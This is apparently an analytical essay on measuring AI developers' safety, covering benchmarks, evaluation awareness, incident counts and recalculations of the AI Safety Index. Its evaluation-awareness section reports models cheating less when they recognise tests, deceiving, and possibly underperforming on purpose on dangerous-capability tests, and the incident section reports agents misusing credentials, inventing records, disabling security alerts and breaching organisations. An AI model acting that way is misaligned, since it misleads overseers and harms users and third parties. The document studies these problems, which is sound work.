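Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and that developers claim to have improved safety only if they have improved it more than capability. Suppose developer A's model scores 82% on a truthfulness test and similarly capable models usually score 80%, while developer B's model scores 70% and models similar to it in capability usually score 60%. A's model has the higher score, but B's has the larger lead over similarly capable models, which is better evidence of safety work. This comparison requires enough other models to establish the usual score, and a two-point lead might be due to chance.

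### What benchmark developers use themselves

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, four of them in industry. They hoped benchmarks would help people measure progress, compare models and hold companies to account. But those in industry said their companies did not include published benchmarks in the safety evaluations they used for real decisions. The companies relied on staff who attack the model, records of what users do, and complaints and other feedback, and they kept changing their tests as they learned more.

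If this is common, outsiders see the scores that matter least inside the company. A developer could greatly improve its internal testing while its published scores stayed the same, or let that testing lapse while its published scores rose. One of the five said safety benchmarks are often part of a public relations campaign. Another worried that they give developers a false sense of safety.

The benchmark developers also explained why published tests become less useful over time. A test no longer distinguishes between models when they all score close to 100%. Public prompts can also end up in the data that companies use to train their next models, so one developer estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published. He was the only one who regularly updated his benchmark. The others had no plans to, and one had given up on the idea because he couldn't tell whether anybody was using his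 benchmark.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as harm. One interviewee, who had built a mental health benchmark, said that even psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful, despite several training sessions and rounds of marking. If only half of them think an answer is harmful, the model's score depends on who marks it. Some interviewees saw this disagreement as a fault to remove, while others saw it as a real difference of opinion that a benchmark should record.

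A sample of five people, mostly from the researchers' own contacts, can't show how common any of this is. Li and colleagues want companies to publish at least an outline of how they test internally, from which readers would learn more about effort than from another public score.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can also make a score misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $r_0$ when it takes its work to be real and at rate $r_1$ when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share $a$ of the tests, its developer will observe

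$$\text{observed rate} = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0$$

Suppose A's model cheats on 10% of the tasks it doesn't recognise as tests and on 2% of those it does. If it recognises 20% of tests, A will measure a cheating rate of 8.4%. The next model cheats at the same two rates but recognises 80% of tests, so the measured rate falls to 3.6%. It still cheats on 10% of customers' tasks, because it doesn't mistake them for tests.

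OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI, trained two OpenAI models not to pursue hidden aims. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, deceptive behaviour dropped from around 13% to 0.4%. But the models often noted in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers established that this awareness reduced the deception. The training may have worked well, but those two percentages don't measure its effect in normal use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) confirms that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model does what its developers intend.

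Some American companies' models can tell when someone is evaluating them. Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both from Chinese developers, can too, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

Measuring $a$ is difficult because a model might not mention what it has noticed. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anyone counting only the disclosures would think awareness had fallen by almost four-fifths. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.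 The report adds that a model could deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous abilities, which would make it look safer than it is.

On 3 December 2026 OpenAI published *How we measure alignment*, which describes three methods: fixed tests, monitoring of models during training and use, and audits that actively search for misbehaviour. The company warned that evaluation awareness could lead it to overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI finds each generation of models better at spotting tests, so a scenario that seemed real to one model can look artificial to the next. Models can recognise even simulations built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety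 tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that the UK institute has separately warned policymakers that the monitoring of models is advancing too slowly compared with the models.

OpenAI's evidence includes a case where models that often recognised a test did worse in it than in real use, the opposite of the usual worry that awareness of being tested makes a model look too good. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) uses a test of whether a model respects warnings it encounters while working. It compares the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. The models' outputs mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5%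 of the real ones.

A model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it recognized the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but in only 22.8% when they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warnings for part of an attack. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment in which telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions. The test cases and the real ones were only roughly matched, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

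A newer model from Anthropic may react differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This seems to contradict Hsu and Arnesen, but the added line hints at what is being measured, which their neutral statement didn't. peralice calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 cheated anyway on a different task with exploitable flaws.

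Two tests of the same misbehaviour can give quite different results, so a "cheating rate" means very little without the name of the test. On peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 about 30%. Gray Swan, a startup that tests models, found a rate of 4.1% for both across its 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*.

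Even an unchanged score can be interpreted in more than one way. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of awareness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published on thezvi, predicts that evaluations will become more misleading over time and concludes that OpenAI is losing ground. That conclusion follows if awareness makes the model look better than it is. If awareness makes the model look worse, as it did in Hsu and Arnesen's test, the same score could hide an improvement.

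Ranking models may be safer than estimating how often they misbehave. OpenAI reports that models that did better in its evaluation still tended to do better in real use, even though the evaluation underestimated how often all of them misbehaved. Hsu and Arnesen say the company is starting to track the gap between evaluation and real-use rates directly. If a developer published both rates, readers would have some basis for deciding whether a falling rate came from better behaviour or better guessing.

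### Counting incidents

Incidents happen in real use or real testing, so they are less artificial than benchmark results. But somebody has to notice them, decide that they count and make them public. OpenAI's audits found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task or invented records without telling the user. In an earlier case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them. Companies might differ on whether to log that case as a security incident or a misunderstanding.

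With a common definition, the number of reported incidents is

$$\text{reported} = \text{true incidents} \times \text{detection rate} \times \text{disclosure rate}$$

Suppose A has 100 incidents, detects 60% of them and discloses every one it detects. B has 200, detects 20% and discloses half of those:

| Developer | True incidents | Detected | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 200 | 40 | 20 |

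Developer A has half as many incidents as developer B but appears three times as bad, because A makes 60% of its incidents public and B only 10%. The sixfold difference in disclosure outweighs the twofold difference in incidents.

If B then matched A's detection and disclosure, its count would rise from 20 to 120 with no increase in actual incidents. A could halve its count by detecting half as many of its incidents. A regulator that fined companies for each reported incident would give them a reason to look less carefully.

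The detection rate is hard to know because nobody can count unnoticed incidents. It can be estimated by comparing two independent searches of the same period. Say that A's monitoring software finds 60 incidents and a separate audit finds 50, including 30 that the software also found. The software therefore caught 60% of the audit's incidents, so the true total is probably around 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The estimated total is too low if both searches miss the same subtle incidents, which is likely if a model is good at hiding what it does.

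In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Google confirmed a case from May only in September, after a press report. At the end of August, a tally of the companies' own disclosures of these cases would have shown three breached organisations for Anthropic and none for Google.

This doesn't show that Google's models were better behaved. Nor does it show that Google hides most of its incidents, since one case can't establish a disclosure rate and a company may have good reasons to wait, such as giving a victim time to fix the security flaw. The delays were also similar, at about three months and four. The clearest difference is that Anthropic announced its cases, while Google confirmed its case after a journalist reported it. A count should therefore record who first made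 each incident public. If outsiders keep revealing incidents that a company hadn't mentioned, its own count is probably missing others.

### Dividing by usage

A company with ten times as many users will probably have more incidents even if its models are equally safe, so it seems fairer to divide the count by usage. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) did this for the whole industry to help insurers judge AI risk. Their incident index combines public incident reports, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about abuse, such as banned accounts. Their usage index combines numbers of users, messages and tokens (the pieces of text that models process) with companies' spending on AI models, which counts double.

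From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.77 times its starting value and the usage index to 19.26 times. The ratio of incidents to usage fell by over 80%, to 19.6% of its starting value. To see whether one source was responsible, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio leaving out each source or pair of sources. It fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception used only incidents from the two companies' disclosures, and they attribute it partly to missing data for 2023.

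Recalculating the incident index without some of its sources can't reveal a bias that most of them share. Trout and colleagues suspect that public incident reports increasingly miss incidents, as AI becomes routine and journalists lose interest. Companies' figures rise when the companies invest in detection, and they combine harm that happened with misuse that the companies stopped. The number of lawsuits depends on which cases lawyers think they can win. The paper calls the index's construct validity weak, and notes that three annual figures are too few to establish a trend statistically.

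How far the ratio falls depends heavily on what is divided by what:

| Incidents | Usage | Period | Final ratio (start = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident reports | Companies' spending on AI models | 2023–2025 | 8.7% |
| Lawsuits | Companies' spending on AI models | 2023–2025 | 12.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation actions and reports | Daily ChatGPT messages | 2024–2025 | 87.5% |

Only the last row takes both figures from the same company. Its ratio, OpenAI's moderation figures per message, fell by 12.5% in one year, while public reports per dollar fell by an average of about 70% a year. Better detection at OpenAI might explain the difference, or the first two ratios might exaggerate the improvement.

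Dividing incidents by usage also lets a company lower its incident rate by adding low-risk usage. Google runs AI on every search query, which Trout and colleagues say inflates its token count. A developer that added a harmless AI summary to a popular website could multiply its usage by ten and cut its incident rate by 90%, with no change to the product that caused the incidents. The usage figure should cover the activity in which the incidents could have happened. Anthropic's three breaches happened during evaluations, so it would be better to divide by the hours its agents spent on security tests than by the number of customer messages.

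The total still matters to the public, because two developers with the same failure rate can differ widely in the total harm their models might cause. Yu and colleagues tested how models answer American teenagers in mental health scenarios. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below a good standard 12.5% of the time. After allowing for how many teenagers use each service and how serious the failures were, Yu and colleagues put the potential harm from the OpenAI model at about 14 times that from Anthropic's. This is a rough estimate of exposure that relies on assumed figures for how often teenagers ask, not a count of people harmed.

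Harm can also get worse while the incident rate falls. Trout and colleagues think the most serious incidents are becoming more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents per million uses one year, each costing someone $1,000, and 20 the next, one of which costs $1 million. The rate has fallen by 80%, but the cost has risen tenfold. Reporting incidents by severity would reveal this, provided the developer set the severity levels before it knew which incidents it would have to classify.

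## Ranking developers against each other

Most rankings score each developer on each kind of safety work, such as testing or security, and average the scores. Whether the average means anything depends on what kind of numbers the scores are and how they are weighted.

### What different kinds of numbers permit

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens divided measurement scales into four types, according to how freely one can renumber the results without changing what they mean.

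| Scale | Example for a developer | Harmless renumbering | What one can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Country of its headquarters | Any, if different countries keep different numbers | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Letter grade for its safety framework | Any that keeps the order | More or less |
| Interval | Date of its first safety framework | A new starting point or unit | Sizes of gaps |
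| Ratio | Hours of external testing | A new unit | Multiples, such as twice as much |

A developer with 200 hours of external testing has twice as much as one with 100, whether the time is counted in hours or minutes. Letter grades give only an order, so a B isn't twice a D, and nobody knows whether the step from D to C is as large as the step from B to A. Stevens allowed medians and ranks for ordinal data like these grades but not averages, because an average depends on the size of the steps.

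American universities usually count an A as 4 points, a C as 2 and an F as 0. Suppose one developer gets an A for testing and an F for security, while another gets a C for both. They tie with an average of 2 points. The first developer would lead by 2.5 to 2 if an A were worth 5 points, and the second would lead by 3 to 2 if a C were worth 3. All three scales keep the grades in the same order, so we can't tell from the letters alone which developer is better. That depends on whether excellent testing can compensate for an F in security.

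Stevens admitted that people who average ordinal data often get useful results, and many statisticians consider his rules too strict. A practical compromise is to calculate the average and then check whether the ranking stays the same when the categories are assigned other reasonable numbers.

Some comparisons survive all of them. One developer dominates another if it scores at least as well on every indicator and better on at least one. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two developers' scores on indicator $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight, the difference between their totals is

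$$\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - y_i)$$

When one developer dominates another, no term in this sum is negative and at least one is positive, so the dominant developer ranks higher with any positive weights. Renumbering the grades without changing their order can't reverse the result either. Anyone who disputes the ranking has to dispute the scores or the choice of indicators.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

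The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) covers nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Benchmark scores, safeguards, privacy, incidents, military use |
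| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling extremely capable AI |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published documents, voluntary pledges, incident reports, positions on regulation |

The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. They arranged the evidence by indicator and gave it to seven outside experts on AI and its governance. Each expert graded only the domains that matched their expertise, and gave every company one letter grade per domain. They graded against an absolute standard, not relative to the other companies. The institute averaged the experts' grades into a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores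 into an overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

The experts had no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. They could emphasise what they thought mattered most, but the same indicator could then count for one company and not for another. Military use of AI was a new indicator in this edition, and all nine companies have some military involvement or face allegations of it. According to the institute, the reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that the panel's view of military policies isn't evidence that military use alone makes a model unsafe.

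Each domain has a fixed weight of one sixth of the overall score. If a reviewer treats all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four on governance counts for about 4.2% of that score, and each of the ten on information sharing for about 1.7%. A company would then raise its score more by improving its whistleblowing policy than by publishing its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model), though possibly nobody intended this.

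Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and they ranked in the bottom four. Companies that do less on safety may have less reason to answer. But answering also helps a company's score directly, because it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing and can reveal good practices the company hadn't published. For example, Google DeepMind and Meta have not published a whistleblowing policy, but the reviewers learned about their arrangements partly from the survey.

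The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, or check what companies tell it. It couldn't assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. A high score therefore partly reflects how well a company documents its work.

### Recalculating the scorecard

The table gives the domain grades in the order above. The second-to-last column is the average of the six grades on the usual American scale, where a plus or minus changes a grade by about 0.3 points (a C+ is 2.3 and a D− is 0.7). The last column is the institute's overall score.

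| Developer | Risk | Harms | Frameworks | Existential | Governance | Sharing | Letter average | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | 0.57 | 0.88 |
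| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Every published score is higher than the letter average, apparently because the institute rounds scores down to the next letter. Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B− (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), yet it gets a C+ overall. OpenAI's 2.28 gets a C in the scorecard, although the report's text calls it a C+. Two developers with the same letter can therefore differ by up to 0.3 or 0.4 points, or by up to 0.7 if both get an F.

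Anthropic's letter grades are at least as high as OpenAI's in all six domains and higher in at least one. The same is true of OpenAI compared with Google DeepMind, and of Google DeepMind compared with Meta, so no choice of positive weights for the domains reverses the order of these four. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is the most secure because its grade is higher in all six domains, which rounding can't have produced.

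Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is slightly less secure, because both have a C+ for risk assessment but OpenAI has the higher underlying score. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives OpenAI's score as 2.54. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI leads by at most 0.24 points in this domain. Even then, with the other domains weighted equally, risk assessment would have to count for about 68% of the overall score before OpenAI came first, and few people would defend such a weight.

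The nine companies form 36 pairs, and on letter grades one company dominates the other in 31 of them. In each of the other five pairs, the company with the better grade for current harms has the worse grade in most of the other domains where their grades differ. The next table shows how much weight the current harms domain would need for the order to change, again with the other five domains sharing the rest equally. That domain now has a weight of 16.7%.

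| Ahead with equal weights | Behind | Order reverses if current harms count for |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Alibaba Cloud | More than about 39% |
| Meta | Z.ai | More than about 44% |
| xAI | DeepSeek | More than about 36% |
| Z.ai | xAI | Less than about 11% |
| Alibaba Cloud | xAI | Less than about 3% |

Someone who wants to compare effort could reasonably give current harms no weight, because the institute describes this domain as covering demonstrated outcomes, not commitments or processes. Without it, the letter averages for the other five domains are 0.54 for xAI, 0.48 for Alibaba and 0.34 for Z.ai, and xAI moves from seventh place to fifth.

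The numerical scores behind the letter grades might not change the ranking in the same way. The published totals imply that xAI's average without the current harms domain is between 0.64 and 0.78, Alibaba's is between 0.64 and 0.70, and Z.ai's is between 0.66 and 0.72, so xAI could be ahead of both or slightly behind both. The institute could settle this by publishing the domain scores as numbers.

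xAI got its F for current harms after its chatbot, Grok, reportedly produced sexual images of children on a large scale. Many readers would find it absurd to leave this out of a ranking of how responsibly companies behave. They would be right about that ranking, but it would answer a different question from a ranking of safety effort.

The weights matter for these five pairs, but the distances between grades don't matter for any pair. Z.ai's letters, from best to worst, are C−, D, D−, F, F and F, while xAI's are D, D, D−, F, F and F. Z.ai has an equal or better letter at every position, so its total is higher however the letters are numbered, as long as all domains count equally and use the same numbering. The same comparison puts all nine companies in the order of their letter averages. Spacing can decide a ranking, as the two developers who tied at the start of this section show, and it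 could still affect the domain letters here, since each averages several experts' grades.

That order differs from the published one in one place. Alibaba's letter grades match Z.ai's in five domains and its governance grade is higher, yet Z.ai ranks fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba sixth with 0.87. Z.ai must have scored higher within some of the letter grades they share. The difference in governance is also hard to interpret. The reviewers cited a case of retaliation against a whistleblower at Alibaba, but they had little evidence about Z.ai and disagreed about what to conclude from that.

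Answering the survey could change a developer's overall score by more than a gap of 0.01. Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba didn't. If a reviewer weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally and gave 4 points for a completed survey and 0 for none, completing it would add about 0.07 to the overall score.

### How often a small gap shows the wrong order

The institute publishes no margin of error for its scores, and outsiders can't calculate one without the individual grades. A rough estimate is still better than treating the scores as exact. Suppose four experts grade each domain, and their grades for a company typically differ from the true value by 1 point, or one whole letter. The average for a domain then has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$. If errors in different domains are independent, averaging six domains reduces this to $0.5/\sqrt{6}$,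 or about 0.2.

When two companies each have a standard error of 0.2 and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability that their scores show the right order is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{0.2\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the true gap between them and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the true gap were 0.38, the size of Anthropic's published lead over OpenAI, the scores would show the right order about 91% of the time. For a gap of 0.27, like the one between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is 83%. For a gap of 0.01, like the one between Z.ai and Alibaba, it is 51%, little better than chance.

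If the independence assumptions are wrong, the order could be more or less reliable than the formula suggests. An expert who is strict with every company lowers all their scores together, which leaves the gaps intact and makes the order more reliable. An expert who admires one company may raise its grades in several domains, which makes the order less reliable. Readers currently can't tell whether a C means that every expert gave a C or that a B and a D were averaged, so the institute could report how widely the experts' grades varied without revealing who gave which grade.

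### Scoring the frameworks alone

SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, publishes a much narrower ranking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), scores twelve companies only on their published safety frameworks. It uses 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept. The criteria have fixed weights within four dimensions, and each dimension counts for a quarter of the total score.

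A framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, where 0% means no mention and 100% means exemplary treatment. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can point to the passage it thinks the team misread.

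Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, which Stelling and colleagues describe as triple the median. The comparison shows that much better frameworks are possible without inventing anything new. But the percentages come from seven verbal levels with uneven steps, not a ratio scale, so they don't show that such frameworks would be three times as good, or that Anthropic's is four times as good as Cohere's.

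Five companies appear in both rankings.

| Developer | Overall score in the Index | Index grade for frameworks | Stelling and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 16% |

The rankings put nine of the ten pairs of developers in the same order and differ only on Google DeepMind and Meta. But two of the orders in the last column would reverse if a single dimension counted double. Anthropic leads OpenAI on treating and governing risks, while OpenAI leads on identifying and analysing them. If risk analysis counted double, OpenAI would come first with 32.2% to Anthropic's 31.6%. Meta is ahead of Google DeepMind on three of the four dimensions but behind on risk treatment, and doubling the weight of that dimension would put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta.

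Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement over Google DeepMind and Meta to their own focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework describes in detail how its models could cause catastrophes, whereas Google DeepMind's often leaves the company free to decide later. The Future of Life Institute also considers research, testing and incidents, where Google DeepMind does much better than Meta. On frameworks alone, the gap between the institute's grades of C and C− could be tiny, since both are rounded, and Stelling and colleagues' scores for the two companies differ by one percentage point. Neither gap is good evidence about which company has the better framework.

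A good framework doesn't guarantee good practice. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. A company with careful internal procedures but a vague framework would score too low. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons, so readers can look for favouritism.

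### Agreement that isn't independent

SaferAI had published earlier ratings in July 2025. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that they also used 65 criteria and a scale from 0 to 100%. The five companies ranked in the same order as in the later paper, which is unsurprising because the same organisation used much the same method. In its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute called the findings similar to those of its own Index, because Anthropic came first and OpenAI second in both.

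This agreement supports the ranking less than it seems to, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence from SaferAI for the frameworks domain of its 2026 edition. If SaferAI had overlooked an important passage in OpenAI's framework, the experts might have overlooked it too. Jacobs and Wallach warn about this problem, in which measures agree because they share a mistake.

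The overlap is limited, however, because the experts did their own grading and frameworks account for only one of the six domains. Anthropic's letter grade is also at least as high as OpenAI's in the other five. But all of these assessments rely heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a company with unusually good writers could do well in all of them. An independent check would need a different kind of evidence, such as an auditor's inspection of a company's records.

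### Why raters disagree

Investors have had this problem for years with ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance record. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six agencies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, averaging 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One agency could rate a company among the best in its industry while another rated it mediocre.

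Berg and colleagues traced the agencies' disagreement to three causes. Agencies can differ in scope; one might include lobbying while another ignores it. They can differ in measurement, as when one judges how a company treats its workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. They can also give the same subjects different weights. To separate these causes, the researchers sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories and estimated how each agency combined them.

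Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement between the agencies, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%, so giving all the agencies the same weights would have removed very little of it. People who argue about a ranking often argue about its weights, which are easy to see and change. The breakdown may be different for rankings of AI developers, but this result is a reason not to call a ranking robust just because it changes little under different weights.

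The disagreement over Google DeepMind and Meta has at least two of these causes. The Future of Life Institute's scope is much wider than SaferAI's, and the two organisations measure frameworks differently. The Institute asks experts for a single letter grade, while SaferAI adds up 65 scores. They also differ in what can earn credit. Z.ai and Alibaba have no published framework, but both got a D− for frameworks, partly because the experts credited them for having dedicated safety teams. Stelling and colleagues didn't score companies without a framework. The assessments also cover different periods. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, while the Index's experts saw its February 2026 replacement, which weakened a promise to pause.

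Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced the scores it gave in individual categories. The same could happen in the Index, where one expert may grade a company in several domains. Anthropic has the highest grade, or ties for it, in all six domains. That could reflect consistently better work, or its reputation could have helped it in the domains with the least evidence. Having different experts grade each domain would reduce the problem but require a larger panel.

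### Mistral's objection

Mistral, a French company that first appeared in the Index in 2026, came last and disputed the method. It publishes many open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, an AFP news agency report, quotes Mistral's complaint that the assessment was made for closed models and penalises open ones. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the company says its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can build the safety controls they need. It also says there is a risk in letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everybody else.

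Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, replied that he had expected more from a European company, given Europe's leading role in regulating AI. Mistral says it complies with the European Union's AI law. Tegmark also said the institute had contacted Mistral many times but the company never answered the survey. That explains why the experts had so little information about Mistral, but Tegmark didn't address whether their criteria suit open models.

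Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, asked Tegmark and Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, about the wider pattern in the ranking. The top four companies are American and sell closed models, while Mistral and the Chinese developers of open models are near the bottom. Both cautioned against concluding that openness explains the ranking, because xAI, an American company with closed models, scored about the same as DeepSeek, a Chinese company with open ones. Tegmark added that the top three are also the richest companies and have worked on this the longest, but declined to say which explanation was right.

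The objection is stronger for some indicators than for others. One of the nine indicators for current harms is whether a company stops its customers from removing a model's safeguards by training it further. A company can hardly do this once people have downloaded the model. Whether it should lose points for that depends on what the ranking measures. Open models may be harder to keep safe, which matters in a ranking of risk but doesn't show a lack of effort.

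Releasing open models doesn't explain Mistral's F for governance, because a company that does so can protect whistleblowers as easily as any other and can also publish a safety framework. Alibaba and Z.ai also release many open models, but they got a C− for current harms, while Mistral got an F. The institute attributes part of Mistral's result to poor scores on safety benchmarks.

Every other company's letter grades are at least as high as Mistral's in every domain and higher in at least one, so Mistral ranks last under any set of positive weights. But DeepSeek's grades are higher only on current harms, the domain where the objection is strongest. Mistral therefore has a reasonable case against being placed below DeepSeek, which also releases open models, but almost none against being placed far below Anthropic. The institute could test the objection by removing the indicators that don't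 suit open models and asking the experts to grade current harms again.

### From ranks to bands

A publisher can run most of these checks before releasing a ranking. Dominance is the natural one to check first, preferably with unrounded scores rather than letter grades. If one developer dominates another, the publisher can state their order without defending any particular weights.

For the remaining pairs, choosing a reasonable range of weights before looking at the results makes it harder to pick one that protects the expected winner. One simple rule is that no domain may count for more than twice as much as any other. With the Index's letter grades, this rule allows only one reversal, in which xAI passes Z.ai if risk assessment and safety frameworks both count double. Leaving out each domain in turn is a harsher test, and it also moves xAI above Alibaba when current harms is omitted.

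The publisher should vary the measurements as well as the weights, because weights may be the smallest source of disagreement. The Future of Life Institute could recalculate its scores without each expert in turn, which would show whether one person's opinion decides a company's rank. It could also ask a second panel to grade a few companies from the same evidence. SaferAI could have an outsider score a sample of its 780 items without seeing the original scores.

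Companies that these checks can't separate belong in the same band. With a standard error of 0.2, a true gap of about 0.36 shows up in the right order 90% of the time. If a new band starts wherever neighbouring companies are at least that far apart, the Summer 2026 scores produce four:

| Band | Developers | Published scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | 2.66 |
| 2 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 2.28, 2.01 |
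| 3 | Meta | 1.32 |
| 4 | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | 0.88 to 0.33 |

Changing the weights within the two-to-one rule never moves a company past one in a different band. But the band boundaries depend on the assumed standard error. If the true standard error were 0.3, the required gap would be about 0.54, and only two bands would remain, one with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and one with the other six companies.

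Bands lose some information. Z.ai is 0.41 points ahead of DeepSeek, which would be enough to separate them if xAI didn't score between them. The publisher can add a sentence making that comparison and print the domain scores next to the bands for readers who want to weight them differently. A company just below a boundary will still have a reason to pursue the last few hundredths of a point, but companies in the middle of a band will have less reason to do so.

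Bands also make small mistakes less harmful. NDTV published a version of the AFP report that swapped DeepSeek and Z.ai, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. Readers who saw only the ranks would have thought DeepSeek was well ahead of Z.ai, whereas a report that used bands would have put both in the fourth band.

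## Comparing a developer with its own past

Comparing a developer with its own past avoids some of the disputes about rankings. A company that releases open models this year probably did so last year, so an objection like Mistral's mostly no longer applies. But the measurement can change between the two dates, and a reader who sees only the two figures can't tell whether a difference comes from the company or the measurement.

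### What has to stay the same

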